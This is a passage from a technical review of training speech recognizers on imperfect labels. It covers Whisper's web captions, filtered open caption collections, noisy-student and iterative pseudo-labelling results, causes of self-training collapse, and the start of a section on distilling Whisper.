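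To compare Whisper with professional transcribers, Radford and colleagues sent 25 recordings, including broadcasts, phone calls and meetings, to five transcription services. The four services that used only people had an error rate a fraction of a percentage point below Whisper's. The fifth, whose transcribers had computer assistance, had an error rate 1.15 points below Whisper's. The average web caption is unlikely to be as good as a paid transcriber's work, so Whisper is probably more accurate than the captions it was trained on. But 25 recordings are a small sample, and Radford and colleagues scored them with a normalizer that they had developed on Whisper's output.

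Radford and colleagues give no error rate for Whisper's training transcripts, so their results don't show how much more accurate Whisper is than those transcripts, if at all. Suppose Whisper has a word error rate (WER) of 8% on audio like its training data. If the transcripts' WER is 16%, Whisper makes half as many errors as they contain. If their WER is also 8%, Whisper has only matched them, and the flat end of the English curve could be the ceiling that Radford and colleagues worried about.

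Filtering removed many of the worst captions before the final Whisper model was trained, so scoring a sample of raw web captions would make the model's improvement over its training captions look too large. A fair comparison would need the error rate of the captions that remained after filtering and Whisper's error rate on the same recordings. Large-v3, a later version, is even harder to judge this way because most of its training text came from an earlier Whisper model.

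### What Whisper learned from its captions' mistakes

Early Whisper models often added the speaker's name to a transcript, and the name was almost always wrong. Many captions include speakers' names, but 30 seconds of audio rarely reveals who is talking. This fits the frequency argument, because the model learned the systematic habit of including a name but had to guess which one, since the names varied from recording to recording. Radford and colleagues removed the behaviour by briefly fine-tuning the model on transcripts without speaker names.

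Another problem came from a mistake in filtering Whisper's training data. Most of the 9,000 hours labeled as Welsh speech with English translations were English speech with English captions. The language detector had mistaken the speech for Welsh, and the rule for mismatched pairs then made each recording a translation example. Welsh therefore appeared to have more translation data than French, Spanish or Russian, but Whisper's translations from Welsh were much worse than that amount would predict.

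Whisper also sometimes skips the first or last words of a segment. It could have learned this from badly timed captions, which put words in the wrong segment. Radford and colleagues attribute such errors to general weaknesses of encoder-decoder models and of the way they align text with audio, and do not trace them to particular captions.

### Classroom recordings with known kinds of error

Researchers can learn more about the labels from smaller collections. *From Weak Labels to Strong Results* (Attia, Demszky and colleagues, 2025) uses 5,235 hours of recorded mathematics lessons for nine- to eleven-year-olds. Most of the recordings have transcripts, which were made for purposes other than speech recognition. The transcripts are not word for word, omit all names, and often have time marks that are wrong by tens of seconds. Transcribers also wrote "unintelligible" for speech that both people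 and recognizers can understand.

The study gives no overall WER for these transcripts, but it gives an example. A teacher asks, "So what would your final answer be?" The matching piece of transcript has eight extra words from an earlier moment and an extra "then". Nine insertions against seven reference words give a WER of 129%.

Before using the classroom data, Attia and colleagues ran an experiment with controlled errors. They took TED talks with good transcripts and corrupted between a quarter and all of the training sentences. In the milder version, each word had a 5% chance of being deleted, a 20% chance of becoming a similar-sounding word or a common misspelling, and a 5% chance of appearing twice. Half of the corrupted sentences also had words missing or added at the ends, as if someone had cut the audio in the wrong place. In the severe version, every word in a corrupted sentence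 was misspelled or missing. They trained a wav2vec 2.0 model on each set and tested each model against clean transcripts. In the table, "LM" means that an external language model helped choose the output.

| Corrupted sentences | Mild, no LM | Severe, no LM | Mild, with LM | Severe, with LM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.40% | 7.40% | 6.77% | 6.77% |
| 25% | 7.50% | 12.72% | 6.82% | 8.16% |
| 50% | 7.89% | 46.73% | 7.06% | 10.57% |
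| 75% | 8.76% | 72.45% | 7.03% | 37.76% |
| 100% | 9.73% | 80.36% | 7.72% | 52.40% |

When every sentence has mild corruption, the stated probabilities imply about 30 errors per 100 words, not counting errors at the ends. The student's WER is 9.73%, so it is clearly more accurate than its labels. If we treat the labels as a teacher with a WER of 30%, the PGR is (30 − 9.73) / (30 − 7.40), or about 0.9. The labels and the student are again scored on different recordings, but that hardly matters here because the corruption did not depend on a recording's difficulty.

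This is a favourable case because the program placed the errors at random. Real captioners make more mistakes where the speech is unclear, and they often make the same mistakes as each other.

The result for severe corruption is harder to explain. With half of the sentences corrupted, the student's WER without a language model is 46.73%, even though the correct spelling should still be the most common label for most words. A plausible reason is that the model uses CTC, so it predicts letters and blanks rather than whole words. If the wrong spellings spread the probability over many letters and positions, the blank can become the most probable output. The model trained entirely on severe corruption wrote "hapne" for "happiness" and "tal" for "talks", which fits this explanation. An external language model can repair many such fragments, and it lowers the WER at 50% corruption to 10.57%.

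Training first on even the worst labels was useful. For the model trained only on severely corrupted sentences, ten more minutes of training audio with gold transcripts reduced the error rate with the language model from 52.40% to 24.49%. When Attia and colleagues trained a model on ten minutes or one hour of gold transcripts alone, it did not learn to output any text.

They trained on the classroom recordings in the same two stages, first with the weak transcripts and then for 500 steps on 10 hours of audio with gold transcripts. They tested on three hours of audio from four other lessons.

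| Training text | WER, no LM | WER, with LM |
|---|---|---|
| TED talks, gold | 55.82% | 50.56% |
| Classroom, weak | 36.23% | 32.30% |
| Classroom, weak, then 10 hours of TED talks, gold | 25.59% | 21.14% |
| Classroom, 10 hours gold | 21.12% | 16.47% |
| Classroom, 10 hours gold and 40 hours of pseudo-labels | 17.45% | 15.09% |
| Classroom, weak, then 10 hours gold | 16.54% | 13.51% |

Training on ten hours of gold transcripts worked better than training on about 5,000 hours of weak ones, but training on the weak ones first still helped. The results ranked in the same order on a second set of classroom recordings.

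The model trained only on weak transcripts had learned to leave out speech. In one sample it transcribed the opening sentences, skipped several instructions to the class and then continued correctly, which gave it a WER of 75% on that passage. Attia and colleagues found nothing in the tone or noise level of the skipped parts to explain the omission, and the training transcripts have the same kind of gap. After the model was also trained on the gold transcripts, its WER on the same passage was 11.36%.

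The TED-talk row suggests that skipping words is partly a superficial habit. TED talks are a poor match for classrooms, as the first row of the table shows, but training on 10 hours of them cut the weakly trained model's error rate from 36.23% to 25.59%. The talks can't have taught the model much about children's voices. More likely, it had already learned what classroom speech sounds like and needed some complete transcripts to stop skipping. Whisper's brief extra training on captions without speaker names worked in a similar way.

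### Titles instead of transcripts

An older experiment used text that was not written as transcripts. In *Training ASR Models by Generation of Contextual Information*, Singh, Okhonko and colleagues (2019) trained a model to produce the titles and post text of 4 million public social media videos (50,000 hours) from their audio. Some of these texts quote the speaker, but others only share a topic with the speech or are unrelated to it. Most would have a WER near or above 100% if scored as transcripts.

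The model first learned from 1,000 hours of speech with ordinary transcripts. In the main phase, about a third of the training batches came from those 1,000 hours and the rest from the videos. A short final phase used only the 1,000 hours again. On the easiest of three test sets, the word error rate was 22.8% for a model trained on the 1,000 hours alone, 18.3% with all the videos added and 17.6% with a subset of 12,800 hours. The subset contained only videos whose text shared at least six longer words with the output of an ordinary recognizer. Over all three test sets, the subset reduced the error rate by an average of 20.8%, and it did better than another 2,000 hours of real transcripts.

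The 1,000 hours of transcripts taught this model to transcribe, and the videos probably taught it about varied voices and recording conditions and about which words belong together, so it would be a stretch to say that the model corrected its titles. The first phase mattered a good deal. In a related experiment that kept only the encoder and mixed in no transcripts during the main phase, adding the first phase lowered the WER on noisy development recordings from 27.6% to 24.7%. Singh and colleagues suggest that without it, the decoder has trouble passing useful corrections back to the encoder, because the text doesn't follow the order of the speech.

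Beating the titles is therefore an almost meaningless test. The more interesting finding is that text matching few of the spoken words can still improve a recognizer, provided the recognizer has learned from another source what a transcript is.

### Open collections and what filtering does

OpenAI has not released Whisper's training data, so others have had to build their own. Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoASR*, started with 3 million hours of English audio and captions from the internet and filtered them down to 1 million. They used Whisper's architecture and changed only the data and some training settings. This let them measure each filter's effect by the average WER of their smallest model, which has 39 million parameters, on 14 sets of short recordings.

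| Captions removed | Hours left | Average WER |
|---|---|---|
| Those not in English | 2,010,447 | 37.2% |
| Also those mostly in capitals or mostly in lower case | 1,367,506 | 32.4% |
| Also those with repeated lines, but not by letter case | 1,207,676 | 22.7% |
| Those with repeated lines and those mostly in capitals | 1,139,722 | 21.9% |
| Those that differ too much from a machine transcript | 908,923 | 20.7% |

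Machine-made captions often contain repeated lines. Because these take the same form across hundreds of thousands of hours, they are a systematic error that more data of the same kind would not have diluted. Dropping the affected captions removed 40% of the hours and lowered the word error rate by 14.5 percentage points.

The last filter compares the uploaded caption with a recognizer's transcript of the same audio. Ngo and colleagues discarded a whole caption file if its WER against the machine transcript was above 50%, and a single segment if it was above 70%. A machine transcript may get words wrong but usually covers all the speech, so it helps expose captions that are incomplete or belong to other audio. The student's training text therefore depends on another recognizer, even though people uploaded the remaining captions. If the student exceeds the raw captions, that is partly because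 the other recognizer helped select its training text.

More data made much less difference than cleaner data. Ngo and colleagues trained a 74-million-parameter model on subsets of the filtered data ranging from 50,000 to 1 million hours, while keeping the total audio processed constant. The twentyfold increase lowered WER by 2.1 points on short recordings and 0.6 points on long ones. They caution that the model may have been too small to benefit from more data.

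They also compared web captions with curated transcripts more fairly, by training the same model on either their captions or the English part of a collection of academic datasets, for the same number of hours of audio. The web captions gave a lower WER on short recordings after 113,000 and 226,000 hours, and after 452,000 hours the two were within 0.2 points. By then, the model trained on the academic set had gone through it four times. Several of the tests also came from the same collections as the academic training data, which should have favoured the model trained on it. On long recordings, the web captions had a clearer advantage.

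The resulting models are nearly as accurate as Whisper. With 769 million parameters, OLMoASR has an average WER of 12.8% on short recordings, compared with 12.4% for Whisper's English-only model of the same size. Whisper's accuracy evidently doesn't depend on anything special in OpenAI's private data. Because Ngo and colleagues have published the list of recordings, anyone could pay for gold transcripts of a sample and measure the error rate of the training transcripts, a figure that is missing for Whisper.

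A group led by Carnegie Mellon University introduced the Open Whisper-style Speech Models (OWSM) in *Reproducing Whisper-Style Training Using an Open-Source Toolkit and Publicly Available Data* (2023). Early versions used public research datasets, whose transcripts are mostly better than web captions. In *On the Effects of Heterogeneous Data Sources on Speech-to-Text Foundation Models*, Tian, Peng and colleagues (2024) used an existing OWSM model to transcribe the training data, then dropped the 15% whose original transcripts matched the model's output least. The average word error rate on English tests stayed at 8.5%.

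Filtering did improve the transcription of long recordings. On those from GigaSpeech, a collection of audiobooks, podcasts and videos, it cut the WER from 17.8% to 13.9%. Deletions fell from 9.3 to 3.7 percentage points, which more than accounts for the improvement. Some long training examples consisted of short clips joined together, with untranscribed speech between them, and a model trained on these learns to skip speech. The classroom model had learned to do so from similar gaps.

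Raw web captions caused more serious problems in *OWSM v4* (Peng, Shakeel and colleagues, 2025), which added YODAS, a collection of 370,000 hours of YouTube audio in 149 languages. The researchers realigned the text with the audio and removed recordings whose language label looked wrong, which left 284,000 hours. An existing OWSM model trained further on these had a WER above 100% in nine of the eleven languages tested on Common Voice, because it often got stuck repeating a few tokens.

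They then used a CTC recognizer to score how well each caption fitted its audio, and discarded any passage that contained a segment from the worst-scoring 10% for its language. This left 166,000 hours. English WER on Common Voice fell from above 100% to 24.3%, and German from 85.7% to 18.7%. Stricter filtering helped in some languages and hurt in others.

A decoder can lower its loss on out-of-sync captions by relying less on the audio and predicting each word from the previous ones. A model that continues its own text in this way easily falls into loops. This would explain the collapse, though Peng and colleagues did not test it. The frequency argument alone would suggest that these captions do little harm, because their words have no fixed relation to the sounds. The damage was surprisingly small on long English presentations, where filtering by score reduced WER from 5.0% to 4.3%.

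For the newest version of the collection, Chen, Takamichi and colleagues (2026, *YODAS v3*) gathered 1.1 million hours of new YouTube audio in 147 languages. They repeated the filtering test in seven of those languages and got different results. In six, the model trained without filtering by score was the best. The exception was English, where removing the worst-scoring 10% lowered the WER from 15.9% to 15.3%.

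Chen and colleagues suggest that YouTube's automatic captions have improved. That seems likely, but their setup also differs from the earlier test in two ways. They started from a model that had already learned from cleaned YODAS captions. They also used only about 100 hours for each language except English, which had 4,500, so discarding data did more harm in the other six. Filtering still helped in English, the only language with enough data to spare some.

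Only 3.7% of YODAS v3 has captions uploaded by a person, down from 20% in the previous version. YouTube's speech recognizer generated the rest. Radford and colleagues worked to keep such text out of Whisper's training data in 2022, whereas a model trained on YODAS v3 learns mostly from the recognizer's output. These captions are pseudo-labels, and the recognizer's errors are repeated across the collection. *Granary* (2025), a dataset for 25 European languages, uses new transcripts generated by Whisper large-v3 instead of web captions for much of its audio.

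### Whisper among newer models

Whisper is no longer the most accurate open recognizer, at least for English. In 2025, Peng and colleagues compared several models on the eight English test sets of the Open ASR Leaderboard. Whisper large-v3 had an average WER of 7.47%. NVIDIA's Canary reached 6.48% after training on about 82,000 hours of transcribed speech, compared with some 5 million hours for Whisper. OWSM's CTC model, trained on 290,000 hours, had about the same WER as Whisper, at 7.44%. Large-v3 has not changed since, and in the leaderboard's 2026 figures, a smaller model trained on its output is slightly more accurate on short English clips.

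These differences are small next to the 29.3% that the LibriSpeech model averaged on unfamiliar recordings in 2022. Whisper also remains a common starting point for new work. *WorldSpeech* (2026) collected 64,970 hours of speech in 76 languages, largely from parliamentary recordings, and fine-tuned a faster version of large-v3. Canary's lead suggests that Whisper had not reached the limit of what is possible in English. It doesn't show whether the captions limited Whisper, because the two models differ in architecture as well as in data.

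## Experiments in repeated self-training

In self-training, a teacher model trained on some gold transcripts produces pseudo-labels for a larger amount of audio, and a student model trained on those labels often becomes the next teacher. Researchers can compare teacher and student on the same test recordings, which they can't do with the people who captioned Whisper's audio.

Self-training is older than today's neural speech recognizers. Zavaliagkos and Colthurst presented work on untranscribed training data at a 1998 workshop on broadcast news, and Lamel, Gauvain and Adda published on unsupervised and "lightly supervised" training in 2002. Lightly supervised training relies on existing rough text, such as the closed captions of a news programme. A common precaution is to keep only transcripts in which the recognizer has high confidence. *Improving Noisy Student Training on Non-Target Domain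 Data for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Ding and Lai, 2022) cites the 1998 work for this practice. According to *Contrastive Semi-supervised Learning for ASR* (2021), repeated rounds of pseudo-labelling were already very effective with the statistical recognizers of the mid-2000s.

### Noisy student training

Park, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Noisy Student Training for Automatic Speech Recognition*, adapted a method from image classification. They used LibriSpeech. Pairs of error rates below give its clean test set first and its harder one second, so 5.5/16.9 means a WER of 5.5% on the clean set and 16.9% on the harder one. In their first experiment they kept the gold transcripts for 100 hours of clean audio and treated the remaining 860 hours as unlabelled. The procedure has seven steps:

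1. Train a recognizer on the gold transcripts, with parts of each spectrogram masked.
2. Combine it with a language model and tune the combination on development recordings.
3. Transcribe the unlabelled audio with the combined system.
4. Drop the transcripts with a low filtering score.
5. Balance the rest, so that its tokens are about as frequent as in the gold transcripts. (This step is optional.)
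6. Mix these pseudo-labels with the gold transcripts and train a new recognizer on the mixture, again with masking.
7. Make the new recognizer the teacher and go back to step 2.

The "noise" in the name is masking by a method called SpecAugment, which blanks out random blocks of the spectrogram during training. In the first generations, Park and colleagues masked two bands of up to 27 of the 80 frequency channels and two stretches of up to 40 time steps, or 0.4 seconds at the usual 10 milliseconds per step. They also slightly stretched or squeezed the audio in time. The teacher transcribes the intact recording, and the student has to produce the same transcript from the altered version. If a mask covers the vowel in "Leeds", the student has to infer the word from the remaining sounds and the surrounding words.

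Language-model fusion adds a second opinion when the teacher chooses its transcript. The program searches for the text $y$ with the highest value of

$$S(y) = \log P(y \mid x) + w \log P_\text{LM}(y)$$

where $P_\text{LM}$ comes from a model that has only ever seen text, and $w$ sets its influence. Systems usually add a correction that keeps the search from favouring transcripts that are too short. Some invented numbers: the recognizer gives "leads" a log-probability of −0.5 and "Leeds" −1.0, so on its own it would write "leads". After "the train to", the language model gives "leads" −6 and "Leeds" −3. With $w = 0.3$ the totals are −2.3 and −1.9, and "Leeds" wins. The LibriSpeech language-model text runs to about 800 million words of books, so the pseudo-labels carry knowledge that was not in the teacher's 100 hours.

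The filter needs some care because $S$ falls as a transcript gets longer. Park and colleagues therefore used a normalized score,

$$s = \frac{S - \mu\ell - \beta}{\sigma\sqrt{\ell}}$$

where $\ell$ is the number of tokens. They fitted $\mu$ and $\beta$ on development recordings, so that $\mu\ell + \beta$ is the typical $S$ for a transcript of that length, and chose $\sigma$ to give the scores a standard deviation of 1. With $\mu = -0.2$, $\beta = -1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, for example, a 25-token transcript typically has $S = -6$. One with $S = -5$ gets a filtering score of 1/2.5, or 0.4.

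They relaxed the filter gradually, with cutoffs of 1, 0.5, 0 and −1, and then no cutoff. If the scores followed a normal distribution, these settings would keep about 16%, 31%, 50%, 84% and all of the transcripts. The score mostly ranked transcripts sensibly, but the generation-4 model produced an empty transcript for one long development recording, which received a high score.

### What the generations added

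The first teacher scored 5.5/16.9 without a language model. The best student, from generation 4, scored 4.5/9.5 without one and 4.2/8.6 with one. The gain is much larger on the harder set, probably in part because the 100 labelled hours were all clean audio while the unlabelled audio included 500 harder hours.

In a second experiment, Park and colleagues used gold transcripts for all 960 hours and took their unlabelled audio from Libri-Light, a collection of about 60,000 hours of audiobooks. WER fell from 1.9/4.1 to 1.7/3.4. The final student scored 1.7/3.7 even without a language model, but it was a larger network than the baseline.

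In control experiments with 100 gold hours, six generations gave better results than three at similar amounts of pseudo-labelled audio. The three-generation run went straight to a filter cutoff of 0 and then to no cutoff, so the two runs differed in how quickly the filter relaxed as well as in the number of generations. Balancing made the results worse because it discarded about half of the pseudo-labelled data.

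The best amount of masking depended on the amount of data. In trials with a smaller network at generation 2, time masks of up to 60 steps gave 5.6/14.5 on development recordings, and masks of up to 100 steps gave 9.2/17.8. At generation 4, when the filter let through far more audio, masks of up to 100 steps were the best of those tried, at 4.7/11.4.

With 960 gold hours, gradual filtering made no difference, and students trained with and without it both reached a WER of 1.7/3.7 on the development recordings. The first teacher made few errors to filter out. Its transcripts of development recordings had a WER of 3.0%, and those with a score above 1 had a WER of 1.5%. For the 100-hour teacher, the same cutoff lowered the WER by about ten points on the harder recordings. Balancing helped a little here, presumably because Libri-Light is so large that losing the discarded audio did little harm.

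### Where the gain comes from

The final student had several advantages over the first teacher: text knowledge from the language model, masked pseudo-labelled input, and 860 more hours of audio. Park and colleagues report the first teacher's results only without its language model. Their tables therefore show that the student alone beats the teacher alone, but not that it beats the combination of teacher and language model that produced its labels.

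Higuchi, Moritz and colleagues (2021) used the same 100 and 860 hours for both comparisons in *Momentum Pseudo-Labeling for Semi-Supervised Speech Recognition*. In the table, "LM" stands for language model.

| Recognizer | Tested without LM | Tested with LM |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 100 hours gold | 13.5/32.4 | 9.1/24.5 |
| Student, labels made without LM | 10.7/25.0 | 7.4/18.4 |
| Student, labels made with LM | 8.9/21.9 | 6.9/17.0 |
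| Momentum student, no LM in training | 9.2/18.1 | 7.0/14.1 |
| Gold transcripts for all 960 hours | 5.8/14.6 | 4.3/10.4 |

The student in the second row was trained and tested without a language model, and its error rates are 2.8 and 7.4 points lower than those of the teacher that produced its labels. It does not beat that teacher combined with a language model. Adding the language model to the labelling step lowers the student's own error rate to 8.9/21.9, slightly better than the labelling system on clean speech and clearly better on the harder set. With only the 360 unlabelled hours that Kahn and colleagues had used, the student and the teacher with its language model are nearly tied, at 9.4/23.9 and 9.1/24.5 respectively.

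So the language model explains only part of the gain. *SlimIPL* (Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues, 2020) left it out of training altogether and got a stronger result. The baseline, trained on 100 hours of human-transcribed speech, had word error rates of 6.2% on clean speech and 16.8% on the harder set. Adding a powerful language model reduced these to 3.7% and 11.4%. The self-trained model reached 3.8% and 7.5% without a language model at any point, so it did about as well as the baseline with a language model on clean speech and much better on the harder set.

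When a language model helps write the labels, its training text can contain the correct transcripts. LibriSpeech's speakers read published books, and those books may also be in the language model's text. *Iterative Pseudo-Labeling for Speech Recognition* (Xu, Likhomanenko and colleagues, 2020) compared language models trained on two large collections of books, one with and one without the books read in the LibriSpeech training audio. The two language models predicted development text about equally well, but WER on the harder test set was 11.1% with the overlapping books and 11.6% without them, even though neither recognizer used a language model during the test. The half-point difference is small compared with the gains in the table, but larger than many differences that papers report.

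Xu and colleagues also tested the effect of masking the input. They trained on 100 hours of labelled audio and then added 360 unlabelled hours. With both masking and a language model, WER dropped sharply as soon as pseudo-labels were added. With only one of them, it dropped more slowly, and with neither, the unlabelled audio did not help. Their explanation is that a model already gives a high probability to its own best transcript, so training on that transcript hardly changes the model. A language model avoids this by changing the transcript, and masking does so by changing the input. In Charikar and colleagues' bound, which is for squared error, the guaranteed gain is likewise zero if the student agrees completely with its teacher.

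Higuchi and colleagues measured the effect of masking without using a language model. With 360 hours of unlabelled speech, their momentum student recovered 63.6% and 81.2% of the gap to a model trained on gold transcripts. When they removed masking from every model in the comparison, the student recovered 39.7% and 48.1%. It still beat the teacher, but by much less.

Keeping the gold transcripts in the mixture seems less important. In *Kaizen*, Manohar, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2021) trained students on 75,000 hours of UK English videos with only pseudo-labels. They used their few gold hours to train the first teacher and for brief fine-tuning at the end. All the results in the next table use a language model at test time, so the comparison is with the teacher and its language model together.

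| Recognizer | 10 gold hours | 1 gold hour |
|---|---|---|
| First teacher | 51.1% | 79.9% |
| Student after one round | 25.5% | 54.8% |
| Student of a continuously updated teacher | 22.7% | 35.3% |

A model trained on 650 gold hours scored 22.4%, so the model that started from ten hours came very close. The student was far more accurate than its teacher, which got four words in five wrong, but it also had a different, more modern architecture. In addition, the language model had learned from the transcripts of those 650 hours and of 13,000 hours of other videos, so the experiment used much more human-written text than "10 hours" suggests.

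More unlabelled audio helped mainly after the first round. Xu and colleagues trained three successive students from scratch, starting from a teacher with a WER of 27.8% on the harder development recordings. With 860 hours of unlabelled audio, the students reached 17.1%, 15.8% and 15.1%. With another 54,000 hours, they reached 16.3%, 12.9% and 11.0%. The extra audio lowered WER by 0.8 points in the first round and about 4 points by the third, perhaps because the first teacher's labels were too poor for the first student to benefit much from it. All these figures, including the teacher's 27.8%, come from decoding without a language model, so they again leave out the teacher's WER with its language model.

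### Larger students and pre-training

Larger networks learn more from the same labels only under some conditions. In *Pushing the Limits of Semi-Supervised Learning for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained networks of three sizes on LibriSpeech's 960 hours of gold-labelled speech, either from scratch or after wav2vec 2.0 pre-training. This pre-training hides stretches of unlabelled audio from the encoder and trains it to pick the right content for each gap from several candidates. It uses no text, so it can't pass on a teacher's transcription errors.

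| Parameters | From scratch | Pre-trained on Libri-Light |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.2/4.8 | 2.0/4.5 |
| 600 million | 2.3/4.9 | 1.7/3.5 |
| 1 billion | 2.6/5.6 | 1.6/3.3 |

Larger networks did worse without pre-training but better with it. Zhang and colleagues then put the pre-trained networks through noisy student training on the same unlabelled audio. The first teacher had 600 million parameters and scored 1.7/3.5 alone and 1.5/3.2 with its language model. A student of the same size scored 1.6/3.1 alone, so it did better than the teacher alone but only about as well as the teacher with its language model, which had produced the student's training labels.

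After three generations, the billion-parameter network scored 1.5/2.8 without a language model, compared with 1.6/3.3 for the same network with only pre-training. A slightly extended version reached 1.4/2.6 with a language model, a record at the time. Self-training therefore improved accuracy even after pre-training on the same recordings, though only by a tenth of a point on clean speech.

### A teacher that changes during training

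Training a new student from scratch in every generation is slow. Xu and colleagues' iterative pseudo-labelling keeps training a single model instead. The model first learns from the gold transcripts. Then, up to 80 times, it relabels some or all of the unlabelled audio and trains on the new labels for ten passes. With 860 hours of unlabelled audio, it reached a WER of 10.7% on the harder development recordings, compared with 15.1% after three students trained from scratch.

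The gains from repeated self-training eventually level off. Xu and colleagues trained a fresh network on the labels of a finished model, and it scored 8.87%, no better than the finished model's 8.83%.

Later methods update the labels even more often. SlimIPL keeps a cache of recordings with transcripts made by earlier versions of the model. Each time the model trains on a batch from the cache, SlimIPL has a set probability of replacing that batch with new recordings that the current model has just transcribed. The model therefore always learns from slightly outdated labels.

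Kaizen and momentum pseudo-labelling use an averaged teacher. If $\theta$ stands for the student's parameters and $\xi$ for the teacher's, the update is

$$\xi \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\xi + \alpha\,\theta$$

with a very small $\alpha$. The teacher is then a running average of all the students so far, which changes more smoothly than any one of them. In Higuchi and colleagues' tests with 860 unlabelled hours, four rounds of ordinary relabelling reached 9.4/20.7, and the averaged teacher led to 9.2/18.1 in the same number of passes.

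With continuous relabelling, "the student beats its labels" means that it beats its earlier labels. The current labels come from a recent version of the student, so they are about as good as the student itself. *Continuous Soft Pseudo-Labeling in ASR* (Likhomanenko, Collobert and colleagues, 2022) reports that a model with 100 gold hours scored 6.2/18.1, and that continuous pseudo-labelling without a language model brought it to 3.9/8.2. A model with gold transcripts for all 960 hours scored 2.7/6.9. Relative to the starting model, the PGR is about 0.66 on clean speech and 0.88 on the harder set.

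Self-training also works on conversational speech. Likhomanenko and colleagues' SlimIPL study started with 300 hours of transcribed telephone calls and added 2,000 hours without transcripts. WER fell from 9.6% to 7.9% on one test set and from 19.3% to 14.2% on a harder one. Training on gold transcripts for all the calls gave 6.9% and 11.4%, so self-training closed a little under two thirds of the gap on both. All of these results were obtained without a language model.

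### How training on one's own labels can collapse

If a model produces an empty transcript for a noisy recording, that transcript becomes the label. Training on it makes the blank symbol more probable on similar recordings, which leads to more empty transcripts. A model that outputs only blanks matches its own labels perfectly, so its loss on the unlabelled audio is zero. Only the gold transcripts, the masking or an older set of labels can correct it.

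Several groups ran into this problem. In the SlimIPL study, relabelling after every update made training with 10 gold hours diverge, and the transcripts became empty. With 100 gold hours, relabelling that often could still work. Silent recordings made the problem worse. The telephone calls included some, and towards the end of training the model produced more and more empty transcripts until the researchers removed the silent recordings. An empty transcript was correct for those recordings, so this was an unusual case of accurate labels doing harm.

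Manohar and colleagues found that the teacher has to stay some distance behind the student. They measured this distance as a half-life, the number of updates after which a past student's weight in the average has halved:

$$\tau = -\Delta\,\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

where $\Delta$ is the number of student updates between teacher updates. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\Delta = 1$, the half-life is about 7 updates, and training collapsed almost at once. It also collapsed at 693. Above roughly 2,000 it was stable, but a teacher that changes too slowly holds the student back. Higuchi and colleagues tuned their method differently, by letting the original model keep half of its weight after each pass through the data. Their settings work out to half-lives of about 3,000 to 6,300 updates, which fits.

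Likhomanenko and colleagues found in their 2022 study that collapse was more of a problem with soft labels, which give the student the teacher's full probabilities instead of a single transcript. With 100 gold hours, they had to slow down the relabelling to keep training stable, and the student then scored 4.8/9.5, against 3.9/8.2 with ordinary labels. With 10 gold hours, training on soft labels alone failed at every setting they tried. Soft labels were stable when the teacher stayed fixed, so the instability comes from combining them with a teacher that changes.

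They suggest that this happens because of how CTC works. An ordinary label is a whole transcript, and the loss requires its letters to appear in the right order somewhere in the output. The soft-label loss instead compares the probabilities separately at each time step. If the blank symbol becomes slightly more probable everywhere, every step still matches its target well, so the loss stays low even though the word has disappeared.

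In *Continuous Pseudo-Labeling from the Start*, Berrebbi, Collobert and colleagues (2022) tried to use pseudo-labels from the first update, when the model's output is almost random and its WER is above 90%. Training diverged when the model reused these early labels several times. When they generated new labels each time the model reused a recording, it reached a WER of 15.3% on clean development recordings with 10 hours of gold transcripts. To make training more reliable, they also sampled each label from the model's probabilities instead of always taking the most probable symbol. With sampling, the transcript is not always empty when the blank is only slightly more probable than the other symbols.

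They wanted to avoid a long first phase on gold transcripts because the model can memorize a small set of them. In their tests with 10 gold hours, extending this phase from 10,000 to 40,000 updates raised the final WER from 14.3% to 22.9%. The SlimIPL study, however, had found that a longer first phase helped a great deal with a different 10-hour set. The best length for this phase evidently depends on the gold data and the training setup.

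### When the new audio is different

Most of these experiments use audiobooks for the transcribed audio, the untranscribed audio and the test. With other audio, the result depends on the kind of speech in the test. Higuchi and colleagues started with 100 hours of transcribed audiobooks, added untranscribed TED talks and tested on TED talks. With the momentum method and no language model, WER fell from 33.2% to 17.6%, compared with 12.8% when gold transcripts of the talks were used. The student adapted to TED talks even though its labels for them came from a model that transcribed them poorly.

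Chen, Ding and Lai instead tested on the same kind of speech as their original training data, 178 hours of carefully transcribed Mandarin. They added 1,000 hours of varied video and podcast audio labeled by the teacher, whose character error rate was 4.85% on the test set but 47.1% on the new audio. A student trained on all these labels did worse on the test set than its teacher, at 5.52%. When the added 1,000 hours were similar to the original recordings, the labels had an error rate of 8.38% and the student reached 3.99%.

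To improve results in the mismatched case, Chen and colleagues transcribed each recording twice, with and without a language model, and kept it only if the two versions were nearly the same. This left 323 hours, whose labels still had an error rate of 25.18%. The first student only matched the teacher's error rate of 4.86%. As the teachers improved over the following rounds, more audio passed the filter, and the seventh student reached 4.31%. Training on gold transcripts of the new audio gave 3.54%, so seven rounds closed about 40% of the gap between the original teacher and that result.

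Repeated self-training has remained useful for languages with few transcripts. *Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer and Iterative Pseudo-labeling for Low-Resource Speech Recognition with Transducers* (2023) describes how often to update the teacher as a trade-off between outdated labels and added computation. In 2025 and 2026, developers could also start with a far better teacher than a model trained on 100 hours. *Granary* and YODAS v3, for example, rely on an existing recognizer rather than on a series of student models.

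In the second training method from Kumar and colleagues' bank-call study, the student transcribes the same calls repeatedly, as in the older loop. But its output is graded against fixed Whisper labels, which should protect it from the collapse described above, because an empty transcript would get a poor grade whenever the Whisper label contains words.

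## Models trained on Whisper's output

Since 2022, anyone who needs a teacher model has been able to download Whisper instead of training one. Most projects that do so use distillation, in which a student model, usually smaller, learns to reproduce the output of a fixed teacher. The aim is normally speed, so a student half Whisper's size with the same error rate would be a success. When a student beats Whisper, the improvement is mostly a by-product, and few of the experiments were designed to explain why it happens.

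### Learning from words and from probabilities

A teacher can supply its finished transcript, which the student treats as a pseudo-label, with the same loss as before (here called $L_\text{PL}$). It can also supply the probabilities that it gave to every possible next token. The student then minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$L_\text{KL} = \sum_i \sum_v Q_i(v)\,\log\frac{Q_i(v)}{P_i(v)}$$

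where $Q_i(v)$ is the teacher's probability for token $v$ at position $i$ and $P_i(v)$ is the student's. It is zero when the two agree everywhere. Gandhi, von Platen and Rush (2023), in *Distil-Whisper*, combined the two losses:

$$L = 0.8\,L_\text{KL} + 1.0\,L_\text{PL}$$

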